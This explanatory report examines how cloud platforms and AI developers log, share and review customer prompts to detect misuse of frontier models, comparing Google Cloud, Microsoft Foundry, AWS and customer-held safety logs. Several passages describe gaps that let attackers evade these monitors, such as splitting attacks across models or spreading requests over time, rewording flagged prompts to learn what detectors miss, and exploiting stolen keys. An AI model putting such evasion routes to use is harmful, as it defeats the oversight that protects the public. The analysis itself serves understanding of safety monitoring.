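The addendum lasts as long as the project does. A customer can stop using Advanced AI at any time, but the addendum has no procedure for withdrawing consent while continuing to use the models.

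### Why it overrides earlier privacy choices

Many customers had already arranged for Google not to keep their prompts. Master Agreement customers were exempt by default, and others could apply for an exemption through a form linked from an August version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. The November version does not link to the form.

The addendum applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions" and overrides the rest of the agreement where they conflict on Advanced AI. For example, when a bank with a Master Agreement uses an ordinary Gemini model, Google doesn't log its prompts for abuse monitoring. If the bank accepts the addendum in one project to use Fable, Google stores every Fable prompt and answer in that project and may have staff read them. The old arrangement still applies to the bank's other projects.

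Without the override, a customer could accept the addendum and then rely on an older exemption. Anthropic's search for attacks spread over many requests would then not cover the customers who had asked for the most privacy. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain a matching override, under which Anthropic's right to retain Covered Model content supersedes any promise of zero data retention it made earlier.

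However, the addendum also states that nothing in it limits Google's obligations under the main agreement. A company whose negotiated contract forbids Google to store prompts could cite that sentence against the override. Google probably has the better argument, because the override deals specifically with prompts and outputs.

A customer who needs an exemption has two options. Google can agree to different terms in writing, or the customer can seek zero data retention, which some developers offer for specific models. The addendum does not apply to a project approved for zero data retention, but the developer must give that approval, so Google cannot waive the monitoring by itself under this option. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* warns that zero data retention may not be possible for some Advanced AI features.

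### Who searches the logs and who contacts the customer

Google has changed its description of who searches the logs. In August, its documentation named only Google as running automated investigative tools on Advanced AI traffic. By late November, the same passage named "Google and Model Providers". The developers may have started running these tools in the autumn. Alternatively, the August description may have been incomplete, since Google already required Fable 5 customers to share data with Anthropic that month.

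Google's documentation assigns the later steps to Google alone. Its employees may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation, and Google can suspend a customer who ignores the request. This split makes some sense because Google, like Amazon, knows the account, while Anthropic knows the model.

But the two companies would have to pass cases to each other. If Anthropic's classifier flags an answer about altering a virus, somebody has to tell Google which project received it and why it matters. A Google employee reading a customer's explanation may also need Anthropic's help to judge whether it is plausible. Google's documentation doesn't describe how either exchange works or how quickly anyone must review a flag.

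Anthropic's terms give it a larger role in reviewing customer content than Google's documentation does. Customers of Covered Models agree that Anthropic may "retain and perform safety reviews on" their content, and the addendum does not specify whose "authorized personnel" may read the logs. Anthropic's reviewers may therefore be allowed to read prompts that, according to Google's documentation, only Google's employees assess.

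OpenAI's role is less clear. The plural "Model Providers" may include OpenAI, the only other developer with models in scope. But in June, four months before OpenAI's models arrived, Google Cloud's *PublisherModelConfig*, the technical reference for the data-sharing setting, listed Anthropic as the only developer a customer could choose. Google may have added OpenAI since.

### Whether Anthropic receives the content

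Google tells Fable 5 customers that they must share their data with Anthropic. Anthropic tells Google Cloud customers that retained data "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform). These statements seem to conflict.

Google enforces the sharing requirement by rejecting requests from customers who have not named the model's developer in the setting, so every customer of a model that requires sharing has given permission. That doesn't prove that anything reaches Anthropic, because a company can collect permission without using it, as Amazon does with `provider_data_share`.

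Anthropic's contract now allows it more access to customers' content. The June version of its *Service Specific Terms* stated without qualification that its technology gave it no access to customers' content on Google's or Amazon's cloud. The current version makes that statement subject to a new section on Covered Models, which says Anthropic "will process" content from the cloud platforms on the customer's behalf and requires the customer to confirm this to the cloud company. But the section also applies to Bedrock, where Amazon says it does not share content with developers, so the contract describes at least one flow of data that does not currently happen.

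The best evidence that the flow happens on Google Cloud is Google's statement that model providers run tools on the logged data, because it describes a current practice, while the other documents mostly grant permissions. The most likely explanation is that the logs stay in Google's storage and Anthropic's software analyses them there. Both Anthropic's account of where the data is and Google's account of who has access to it would then be correct. Google Cloud also advertises the Google-managed version of Claude as offering "in-boundary data processing", which is consistent with this explanation.

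This resolves the contradiction, but the two companies have not explained whether Anthropic's staff can open the logs, whether flagged content can leave Google's systems, or whether Anthropic can keep any of it after Google's 30 days. Anthropic's phrase does little to answer these questions, because the same article says that Bedrock data "stays in AWS", and Anthropic receives none of it.

A bank or hospital may worry less about the storage than about another company processing its data. For Covered Models, Anthropic becomes a processor alongside Google, under its own data agreement. Google Cloud customers therefore face the legal work that Farris objected to on Bedrock and that Amazon has since largely removed.

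The requirement probably extends to newer models, because Anthropic's terms apply to all Covered Models. Google's documentation mentions only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that wording was already in use in August, before Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out. A customer can check by sending Fable 5.2 a harmless request with sharing switched off.

### How the Cyber Verification Program changes the monitoring

Anthropic's safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work, such as testing whether an outsider could break into a company's own server. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains how professionals can apply to have the safeguards relaxed. The program has separate tiers for defensive work, authorised test attacks, and authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden in every tier.

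On Google Cloud, the addendum covers some models only when a customer uses them within the program. For example, Google doesn't treat everyday use of Claude Opus 5.5 as Advanced AI, but it logs every prompt and response when a customer uses the model within the program with the `advanced_ai_enabled` setting on.

A customer first links its Google project to Anthropic by running a command that shows it controls the project. After Anthropic approves the application, the customer turns on its tier, accepts the addendum and enables data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it plans to use.

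Google had listed these models as Advanced AI in August but noted that the program did not yet work on its cloud. The program opened there in preview on 14 September with Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The tiers Anthropic introduced in October start with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

The extra logging is a condition of the relaxed safeguards. Suppose a tester asks Opus 5.5 for code that exploits a flaw in a mail server. A safeguard might normally block the request, but within the program the model may answer. Whether this is misuse depends on whether the server's owner agreed to the test. The log would contain the request and the code, but it might not show whether the owner agreed.

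Anthropic tries to settle some of this in advance by requiring in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. Every organisation that applies must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can then compare who the customer is, what work it described in its application and what it asks the model to do, which Anthropic can apparently see through data sharing.

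The program also limits how customers can share their access. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access on clients' behalf, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let those clients prompt the model themselves. These limits make it harder for an attacker to hide among a customer's end users.

An organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the program's models for internal work with zero data retention. This leaves a gap in the arrangement, because the organisation then has weaker safeguards and leaves no stored content to review. Anthropic has checked who these organisations are, but that is little protection if someone else gets their credentials.

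Anthropic's setup instructions for the version of Claude it runs itself on Google Cloud include neither the addendum nor the sharing setting, presumably because Anthropic already handles that content. On Bedrock, Anthropic limits the program to customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Those safeguards were not yet generally available in October.

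## Microsoft Foundry: some models run by Microsoft, Claude run by Anthropic

In Microsoft Foundry, how closely anyone monitors a customer depends first on who sells the model, whereas on Bedrock and Google Cloud it depends mainly on how capable the model is. Microsoft sells some models itself, including OpenAI's, and monitors their use with its own classifiers and staff. Anthropic sells and runs Claude in Foundry, so Anthropic rather than Microsoft looks for misuse of it.

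| Models in Foundry | Who runs them | Who looks for misuse | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold directly by Microsoft, such as OpenAI's | Microsoft | Microsoft, with automated checks and sometimes staff | No content |
| Other developers' models on Microsoft's serverless service | Microsoft | Microsoft, with a real-time filter if it is switched on | No content, but possibly contact details and usage |
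| Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | Content, contact details and usage |

A company can use GPT and Claude from the same Azure account. If someone using that account splits an attack between the two models, Microsoft has only the GPT prompts and Anthropic has only the Claude prompts.

### How Microsoft monitors the models it sells

Azure Direct Models are the models that Microsoft itself sells. Classifiers look for harmful content in customers' prompts and the models' answers, and rate its severity. Another system scores each customer's pattern of use. Microsoft says the score rises if harmful content is frequent or severe, or if the behaviour looks intentional, as when a customer repeatedly tries to jailbreak the model.

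When the score suggests abuse, Microsoft may sample the customer's prompts and answers for review. Another AI model normally reviews them first to check whether the system was right, and Microsoft does not store content for this step. An employee may take over if the AI reviewer is unavailable or its confidence is too low.

Microsoft lets these employees read content only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They use secured computers, look up individual requests by reference number, and need a manager's approval. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

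Microsoft keeps the content for human review in a separate store, in the same geography as the customer's Foundry resource, even if the model processed the request elsewhere. It does not say how long it keeps the content or exactly which prompts it stores. It probably stores some prompts that no classifier flagged, because it lets reviewers read content that is merely part of a suspicious pattern. If it stored only flagged prompts, a reviewer looking into 200 variants of a forbidden prompt could miss the one that got past the classifiers.

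The review covers answers as well as prompts, unlike Google's monitoring of its ordinary models. A reviewer can therefore check whether a jailbreak worked.

Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening. Its published procedure doesn't include telling the model's developer.

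### Customers who turn off human review

Customers who don't want Microsoft's staff to read their prompts, or who have no right to allow it, can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. A law firm, for example, might have promised its clients that nobody else will see their documents. Microsoft considers applications only from customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme, so an unknown customer who has just opened an account with a credit card would probably not qualify. Microsoft may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models.

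For approved customers, Microsoft neither stores content for human review nor lets its staff read it. Automated checks may continue, but they must examine each prompt and answer as it passes through. A customer can confirm that storage is off by checking that its resource's settings show `ContentLogging` as `false`. The entry is missing if storage is still on.

Microsoft uses human reviewers for the cases its AI reviewer finds hard, but with modified monitoring no person can look at those cases. Microsoft accepts that detection may be less accurate as a result. A careful attacker might escape detection, and a security company testing its clients' defences might be mistaken for an attacker, with nobody at Microsoft able to read its prompts and clear it. Microsoft tells customers with modified monitoring to be ready to answer a notice so that they don't lose service, and it may ask them to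 accept human review again.

Customers need a separate approval to turn off some or all of the content filtering, which Microsoft calls Guardrails. Any customer can change how severe content must be before the filter blocks it. Someone who stole the credentials of a customer with both approvals could use a model with no filter and no human reviewer.

### What OpenAI learns about Azure customers

Microsoft says that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI, and that the models it hosts do not interact with OpenAI's own services, such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI bans someone from ChatGPT for writing malicious software, that person could try again with an OpenAI model on Azure. OpenAI would not see the new prompts, and Microsoft could see them but might not know about the ban.

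Microsoft's promise covers content, including training data, and doesn't mention other abuse signals. Microsoft could perhaps tell OpenAI how many customers it had suspended, or describe a new jailbreak in general terms, without breaking the promise. But its documentation doesn't commit it to telling OpenAI anything.

### Other developers' models that Microsoft runs

Microsoft runs other models through a serverless interface, where the customer pays by the amount of text and has no machines to manage. Microsoft is the data processor and says it does not share prompts or outputs with the model's developer, as with OpenAI's models.

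The monitoring looks less extensive, though. For these models, Microsoft describes a filter that screens content in real time if it is enabled. It doesn't mention pattern scoring, stored prompts or human review. Such a filter alone would miss an attack spread over many requests. The description covers the older version of the Foundry portal, and Microsoft may do more than it has documented.

Customers can also install a model from the catalogue on virtual machines reserved for them. The customer manages those machines, so it is probably the only party that can examine the prompts.

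Microsoft also knows less about Claude than about the models it sells directly, such as GPT. It has evaluated those models against its own standards for responsible AI, but not the rest of the catalogue, which includes Anthropic's models. Even if Microsoft's staff could read a suspicious Claude conversation, they would have less information to judge it by than they would for a GPT conversation.

### How Microsoft and Anthropic divide the work on Claude

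A Foundry customer buys Claude from Anthropic through Microsoft's marketplace and accepts Anthropic's terms. Microsoft classes Claude as a "Non-Microsoft Product". Microsoft supplies the login system, access controls, billing and the endpoint, the web address that receives requests. Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor for prompts and answers. Anthropic's own staff review the content that its safety systems flag.

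In the April 2026 version of its page on data and privacy for Claude, Microsoft likewise sent customers to Anthropic's documentation for how Claude content is stored and screened for harm. By July, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft also warned in its documentation that automatic safeguards could flag content for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team.

In May, Microsoft told customers that Foundry had no built-in content filtering for Claude at deployment and that they should configure their own. If a customer doesn't, only Anthropic's safeguards check its requests.

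Microsoft has more influence over who gets access. In May, it limited Claude to certain business subscriptions and excluded student accounts, free trials and accounts funded only by start-up credits. By June, it listed a limit of 40 requests a minute to Claude Opus 4.8 for pay-as-you-go customers, and a default limit of zero for Claude Fable 5. These restrictions make it harder to misuse Claude from a throwaway account, although Microsoft doesn't present them as a safety measure and scarce computing capacity may explain them.

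Anthropic alone decides who may use Claude Mythos. Mythos customers must log in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, and can't use an API key, which is a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Thieves have used stolen API keys to run OpenAI's models on Azure.

### What "Hosted on Azure" changed

Claude in Foundry originally ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. In late June 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic added an option called "Hosted on Azure", in which Azure infrastructure handles the request from its arrival through to the chips that run the model (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). The option began with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and now also covers newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. It is the default for models that support it.

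Microsoft said in its launch announcement that Anthropic runs the inference, is the data processor and provides the service guarantee, although the name Microsoft Foundry could suggest that Microsoft had taken over the service. Anthropic described the option as Claude in Azure, "operated by Anthropic".

Anthropic now processes prompts and answers on Azure, and any content it retains stays there, including content that its safety systems have flagged. Data that contains no prompts or answers, such as classifier scores, account identifiers and billing records, goes to Anthropic's systems outside Azure.

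So if a request to Claude Opus 5.5 triggers a classifier, the text stays on Azure while the score goes to Anthropic. Anthropic could compare the score with others from the same customer and then have a reviewer open the text. Microsoft stores the text, but neither company describes a role for Microsoft in the review.

InfoQ took the warning about Trust and Safety review to mean that flagged content could leave Azure. Anthropic's documentation from November says the content is stored in Azure, but a reviewer who opens it from an Anthropic office still sees it outside Azure. Either way, the new option does little for a customer that objects to Anthropic handling its data. InfoQ quoted a practitioner who said that a big Dutch bank didn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how the service handles data. European customers also couldn't keep processing in Europe, because the only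 regional option was the United States.

The option doesn't cover any version of Claude Fable or Claude Mythos. These run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so the content Anthropic insists on keeping is stored outside Azure. Anthropic usually keeps Fable 5 content for 30 days, but keeps it for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as breaking the rules, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Microsoft objected to that policy.

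Microsoft also treats such models as a special case in its own online services. Organisations must separately enable Anthropic preview models that come with data retention, even where other Anthropic models are on by default. Microsoft states that Anthropic handles the retained data as an independent processor, not as Microsoft's subprocessor.

Zero data retention is available in Foundry for sensitive work with other Claude models. Under that setting, Anthropic would have no text to review after answering a request, but would presumably still have the classifier's score.

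### The same division of work on AWS

Claude Platform on AWS divides the work in much the same way. In clause 50.16 of the May Service Terms, AWS had customers acknowledge that Anthropic would process their content outside AWS "in a location of their choosing", and authorise Amazon to send it there. Bedrock customers were angry about sending content to Anthropic, but doing so is part of Claude Platform on AWS, and customers who dislike it can use Bedrock.

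In its user guide, AWS calls the service a third-party offering and warns that Amazon's usual compliance certifications don't cover it. A hospital that relies on Amazon's eligibility under US health-privacy law would have to check Anthropic's arrangements.

The location has since changed, as it did in Foundry. Anthropic now runs the models and stores customers' content on AWS infrastructure. Only customers with workspaces created before 18 September 2026 may still have their content processed elsewhere. A newer customer's prompts can therefore be on Amazon's computers, although Anthropic operates the service and Amazon has no stated role in reviewing them.

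Anthropic sets the limits on how fast a customer can send requests to Claude Platform on AWS. But in Foundry, customers manage those limits through Azure, so Microsoft may be able to slow a suspicious account without closing it.

### What a host sees when it does not run the model

Requests still arrive at the host's entry point, where the host checks the login and passes them on. The host can tell which account and credentials were used for each request and when it was sent. It also has the usage figures for billing.

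The text of the prompt also has to pass through Microsoft's endpoint. Anthropic tells Foundry customers that they can search logs of requests and responses with Azure's tools, which suggests that Microsoft's systems can record the text if a customer wants. Microsoft says it provides the endpoint and collects billing and usage information, while Amazon says it handles identity and billing. Neither says that it checks Claude prompts for abuse on these services.

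Microsoft can detect some kinds of misuse from usage figures, without reading any prompts. If an account normally sends 1,000 requests a day during office hours, then sends 200,000 overnight using a credential nobody has used for months, Microsoft has good reason to suspect that the credential was stolen. It may be better placed than Anthropic to detect this, because it can check whether the same credential has started renting computers or copying files.

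Other misuse leaves little trace in those figures. When a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, the service returns the code for success and marks the refusal inside the response. A host that counted only errors would not notice a customer with a hundred refusals in an hour. Microsoft said in June that customers do not pay for the input of refused requests, so a customer with many requests and an unusually small bill might be triggering safeguards. But Microsoft couldn't tell from the bill whether the subject was a virus or a computer network.

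### Whether Anthropic tells the host about misuse

Suppose Anthropic finds that a Foundry customer is using Claude to write emails that impersonate a bank. The customer might also be running the fake bank's website on Azure. Anthropic can stop the customer from using Claude, but it can't take down the website. Microsoft can take the website down if it knows about it.

According to Microsoft's page on Claude data, Microsoft shares the customer's contact details and usage with Anthropic. The page does not mention Anthropic reporting misuse to Microsoft.

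Clause 50.16.4 of Amazon's terms does allow Anthropic to "share account and usage information" with Amazon. That could include the fact that Anthropic had suspended an account, and possibly the reason, but it less clearly includes the prompts that led to the suspension. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to share anything, and it doesn't mention misuse. The companies may have agreed to more in unpublished contracts.

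If Anthropic blocked a customer, the host might notice a change, because the customer's usage charges would stop and its requests might start to fail. But charges also stop when a customer finishes a project or moves to another model, so Microsoft or Amazon would have little reason to investigate.

If Anthropic wanted to report a suspicious Foundry request to Microsoft, it could send the two reference numbers included with each response. These would point Microsoft to the account behind the request without Anthropic sharing the prompt.

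## Misuse logs held by the customer

Under most arrangements so far, the host or the developer holds any content kept after a request. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Both let the customer hold this content while software continues to search it for misuse. When OpenAI's software finds possible misuse, OpenAI receives a short label and can act on it, whereas Anthropic's flags go to the customer.

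### Why customers wanted it

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 had deterred some large customers. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of the model, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In an August risk report, Anthropic called the rule essential but wrote that it would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

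Anthropic worked on its alternative with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that most of these customers understood the case for monitoring but found it hard to let another company hold their data, partly because of the kind of legal work Farris described on Bedrock.

Many also wanted their own employees to do any human review. Strict rules govern who may see a law firm's privileged papers or a drug company's safety reports, and these firms already have staff trained and cleared to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic heard from a self-selected group of large buyers. A five-person company with no security team might prefer to have Anthropic read its logs.

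### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI already had automated checks that work under zero data retention, but they look at each interaction separately. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example of what these checks miss. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator might ask either question, but together they could point to a planned break-in.

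Suppose an employee of an engineering firm asks those two questions. Under the design in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the firm keeps the first conversation in storage it controls, and OpenAI keeps no copy. When the second conversation takes place, OpenAI's automated system examines it together with related earlier ones. If the system detects a risk, the firm receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity.

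OpenAI can use that label to decide whether to act against the account, such as by suspending it. Its staff can't open the conversations, even after one is flagged. The customer can check its own records and, if it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, appeal and choose what evidence to send.

In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys the customer controls. By late November, OpenAI offered both versions in its developer documentation, along with a third arrangement that does let its staff read prompts.

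| Arrangement | Where the content stays | Whether OpenAI's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure | Yes, if a classifier has flagged it |

If an image may show child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps it for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention, because American law requires OpenAI to report such material.

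After notifying a customer in writing, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for that customer. It can impose Safety Retention only if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

Private Retention may also give the software less data. OpenAI says that for one of its services, it may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" under this arrangement, and that the same policy covers its main text service. If an attacker sends 200 variants of a forbidden prompt and few are flagged, a sample could omit most of the variants.

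### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system has three parts, and customers can turn on whichever they need. The first lets a customer store the data used for monitoring in its own cloud account, such as in Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage or Google Cloud Storage. The second lets the customer encrypt the data with keys it manages. The third is fully automated review, in which Anthropic's employees do not need to read anything. If a customer turns on only the first part, Anthropic's employees would presumably still review its data.

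The software analyses the most recent stretch of traffic, called a "rolling window", for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic's examples are work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and signs that outsiders have obtained a customer's credentials. Flagged patterns go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

Anthropic does not say how long the window is, and accounts of the storage period differ. The DeepLearning.AI article says that customers will have to keep the data for the same 30 days as before. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers would keep it under their own retention policies. The length of the window matters for slow attacks. If the attacker from the earlier example spreads 300 requests over 90 days, a seven-day window would contain about 23 of them and a 30-day window about 100. At a flag rate of 3%, those 23 would produce less than one flag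 on average.

Anthropic's announcement says where the flags go but not whether Anthropic gets a copy, a count or nothing. Wells Fargo's security chief said that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic "operates the detection". Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "automated systems we provide to you", which leaves open who runs the software. Anthropic could count each customer's flags without anyone reading a prompt if it runs the software itself, but it might not know that a flag exists if the customer does.

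Anthropic supplies the system free, but customers pay their cloud company for storing and reading the data and for "egress", which normally means moving data out of a cloud. The egress charge is weak evidence that, in some set-ups, the software fetches the logs and analyses them elsewhere.

The rule that Anthropic's staff read nothing may have exceptions. Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large banks helped with the design. The group's president says they defined, among other things, "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic's announcement doesn't list them.

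A week before Anthropic's announcement, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia compared Anthropic and OpenAI in a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic now offers to leave both with the customer, which is further than OpenAI has gone.

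### How software can read what staff cannot

Software has to decrypt encrypted conversations before it can find a pattern in them. The DeepLearning.AI article objects that a promise about what a company's employees can see doesn't cover what its systems can see, and that neither company had explained how its software would read the data.

One possible method is to combine encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Sai Deep Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for this combination in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing protects data inside the processor while a program works on it, so the people who run the machine can't see the data. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program a machine is running.

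A customer could use these to share its decryption key safely. The machine first proves that it is running the agreed detection program, and the customer's system then releases the key. The program decrypts and searches the conversations and outputs only a label. OpenAI hasn't necessarily built Private Safety Processing this way.

Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties. A developer needs to update its detector quickly when attackers find a new trick, but each update is a new program that could in principle send out whole prompts instead of labels. The customer can check every update, which slows down the defence, or check none, which means trusting the developer again.

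OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and by late November its documentation referred customers to a white paper with an appendix on Private Retention. As of early September, Anthropic had given few technical details, and neither company had published an independent audit. Gogia thought OpenAI's design was entirely feasible, because security products have worked from derived indicators for a generation, but considered verification the hard part.

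### Who can use the systems and how far they have got

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing for eligible business customers and users of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. It doesn't cover personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid. The announcement doesn't mention any outside cloud, so a company that uses GPT through Microsoft Foundry should assume that Microsoft's monitoring applies instead. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout in September. By late November, approved customers could read a set-up guide, which suggests the rollout had begun.

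Anthropic plans to support Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry and its own services, with equivalent controls on each. Organisations apply through a form, but applying does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Anthropic aimed to make the system broadly available in the autumn. In late November its help page still described the rollout as upcoming, while the application page described it as under way, so some customers may have had the system by December.

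Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention. Anthropic offers this only for a customer's own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may pass the option on to their own eligible business customers. On Bedrock, AWS decides on access for each account and model, in coordination with the developer. The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is too broad, because the 30-day rule still applies to every business without an exemption.

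The interim offer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument. Anthropic called retention essential in August, and within weeks it was offering selected customers its most capable models with only single-request checks. The likely defence is that Anthropic or the cloud company knows who these customers are. Knowing them makes deliberate misuse by the customer less likely, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen the customer's key.

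Anthropic says the interim offer changes only the storage and review of content. The company's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems "continue to apply to all traffic", and it may withdraw the offer in response to misuse. The same presumably holds for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. On Bedrock, though, Anthropic doesn't learn of blocked requests, so any enforcement would normally begin with Amazon.

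### A stolen key

Alerting the customer is most useful when the customer is the victim. Suppose a thief copies an insurance company's access key from a carelessly published program and uses it to have a model write malicious software. Each request appears to come from the insurer, but over a week the requests stand out because the insurer's staff normally ask about claims.

The insurer can confirm and stop the misuse faster than anyone else, because it knows that none of its teams writes such software and it can cancel the key within minutes of reading the alert. Anthropic lists stolen credentials among the things its software looks for. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them, though a thief who writes malicious software might well trigger an alert for the malicious software itself.

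A customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security points out. If a flag arrives on Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, the thief has the weekend to keep misusing the model. OpenAI could suspend the account in the meantime based on a high-severity label, but it would risk cutting off the customer's legitimate work. Anthropic's announcement describes no such fallback if the customer ignores a flag, which leaves only the real-time checks.

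A stolen key that only allows requests to a model gives no access to the logs. But a thief with an administrator's login to the insurer's cloud account might be able to delete the logs, block the detector's access or read the alerts. This is easier when the monitoring data is in the same cloud account as everything else, so a careful customer would put the logs in a separate account with different administrators.

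Neither company says it would tell the host. The insurer has good reason to tell the host itself, because the thief may also have rented computers on the insurer's account. The thief's targets may not be warned, because only the insurer can read the prompts that may name them, and it may be busy with its own losses.

### A rogue employee

If a bank employee uses Claude to write a program that copies client records without setting off the bank's alarms, the bank can trace the requests to that employee, look up their job and ask a manager whether anyone assigned the work. Neither the developer nor the host could do this without the bank's help. The bank can also clear an innocent employee, such as a tester with permission to attack its systems.

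Banks have long monitored for dishonest insiders, and Anthropic says companies now want help extending this monitoring to AI agents. For banks, an alert fits into an existing procedure.

The alert helps only if it goes to someone other than the culprit. In a large bank, the security department would receive it. In a small firm, one person may have set up the AI account, manage the storage and receive the alerts. If that person is the rogue employee, they are effectively the customer.

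A company may also prefer to dismiss the employee and tell nobody, even if the program had already reached an accomplice. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would at least know that something serious had happened at the bank, but with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic might not. The host has no announced role in either case.

### A customer that is itself the wrongdoer

If the customer's managers ordered the misuse, the alert goes to the suspects, who learn that they may soon be investigated and may learn how to avoid the next alert. For example, a company using a model to break into a competitor's network could note which conversations were flagged, reword them and try again. After enough attempts, it would have a fair idea of what the detector misses.

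Screening makes this case less common. A gang with a new shell company and a credit card would probably not qualify for either system, so its Fable prompts would stay on file for 30 days as usual. The culprit is more likely to be an established business, such as a seller of surveillance software or a firm whose executives decide to steal a rival's designs.

OpenAI's label is most valuable here, since OpenAI can suspend the customer without the customer's cooperation. But a firm that attacks strangers would get much the same label for serious cyber risk as one that tests its clients' defences with permission, and OpenAI can't read the conversations to tell the two firms apart. If the customer appeals, the customer chooses which conversations to show.

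OpenAI could move the customer to Safety Retention and have staff read what the classifiers flag. But it has to give written notice first, and the arrangement appears to cover only later use. A customer misusing the model could stop, or switch to another company's model, before OpenAI stored any prompts. Earlier conversations would remain in the customer's own storage, and neither company explains in its announcement how it would stop a customer from deleting them.

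A developer also can't produce records it never had. When a court in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had no logs of theirs to preserve. The DeepLearning.AI article notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against the developer could be used to obtain logs on a customer's servers.

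With Anthropic's system, the remaining safeguards are the real-time classifiers, Anthropic's power to withdraw the arrangement, and whatever Anthropic learns from running the model. Where Anthropic runs Claude, as in Foundry, it could notice that one account draws an unusual number of refusals and suspend that account. On Bedrock, Anthropic would not have a count of each account's refusals. Amazon would not have stored the content either if the customer had chosen the `none` mode. The logs may be on Amazon's disks, in the customer's S3 storage, but the customer controls the keys and access rules. In the worst case on Bedrock, only the people whose activity was flagged would receive the flag.

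Some customers sell products built on Claude, so the misuse may come from a customer's own client. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers to other businesses, said of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that "customer data and identities never leave our side". If one of Cognition's clients misused the product, the flag would presumably go to Cognition, which is not the suspect and knows who the client is, but would have to investigate a business that pays it.

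### Activity spread across several customers

Both companies give coordinated misuse as a reason for their systems. OpenAI mentions bad actors who "coordinate across accounts", and Anthropic says data must be correlated "across time and accounts". Neither says whether those accounts can belong to different customers. One customer may have dozens of accounts, so the software could do everything OpenAI and Anthropic promise without comparing activity across customers.

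Comparing logs between companies would be difficult by design, because each customer's logs are in its own storage under its own keys. Matching a prompt sent from a bank's account with a near-copy sent from a hospital's would require some trace of both prompts, such as the anonymised fragments Google uses for its Frontier Models, to be collected in one place. Neither announcement describes collecting such traces.

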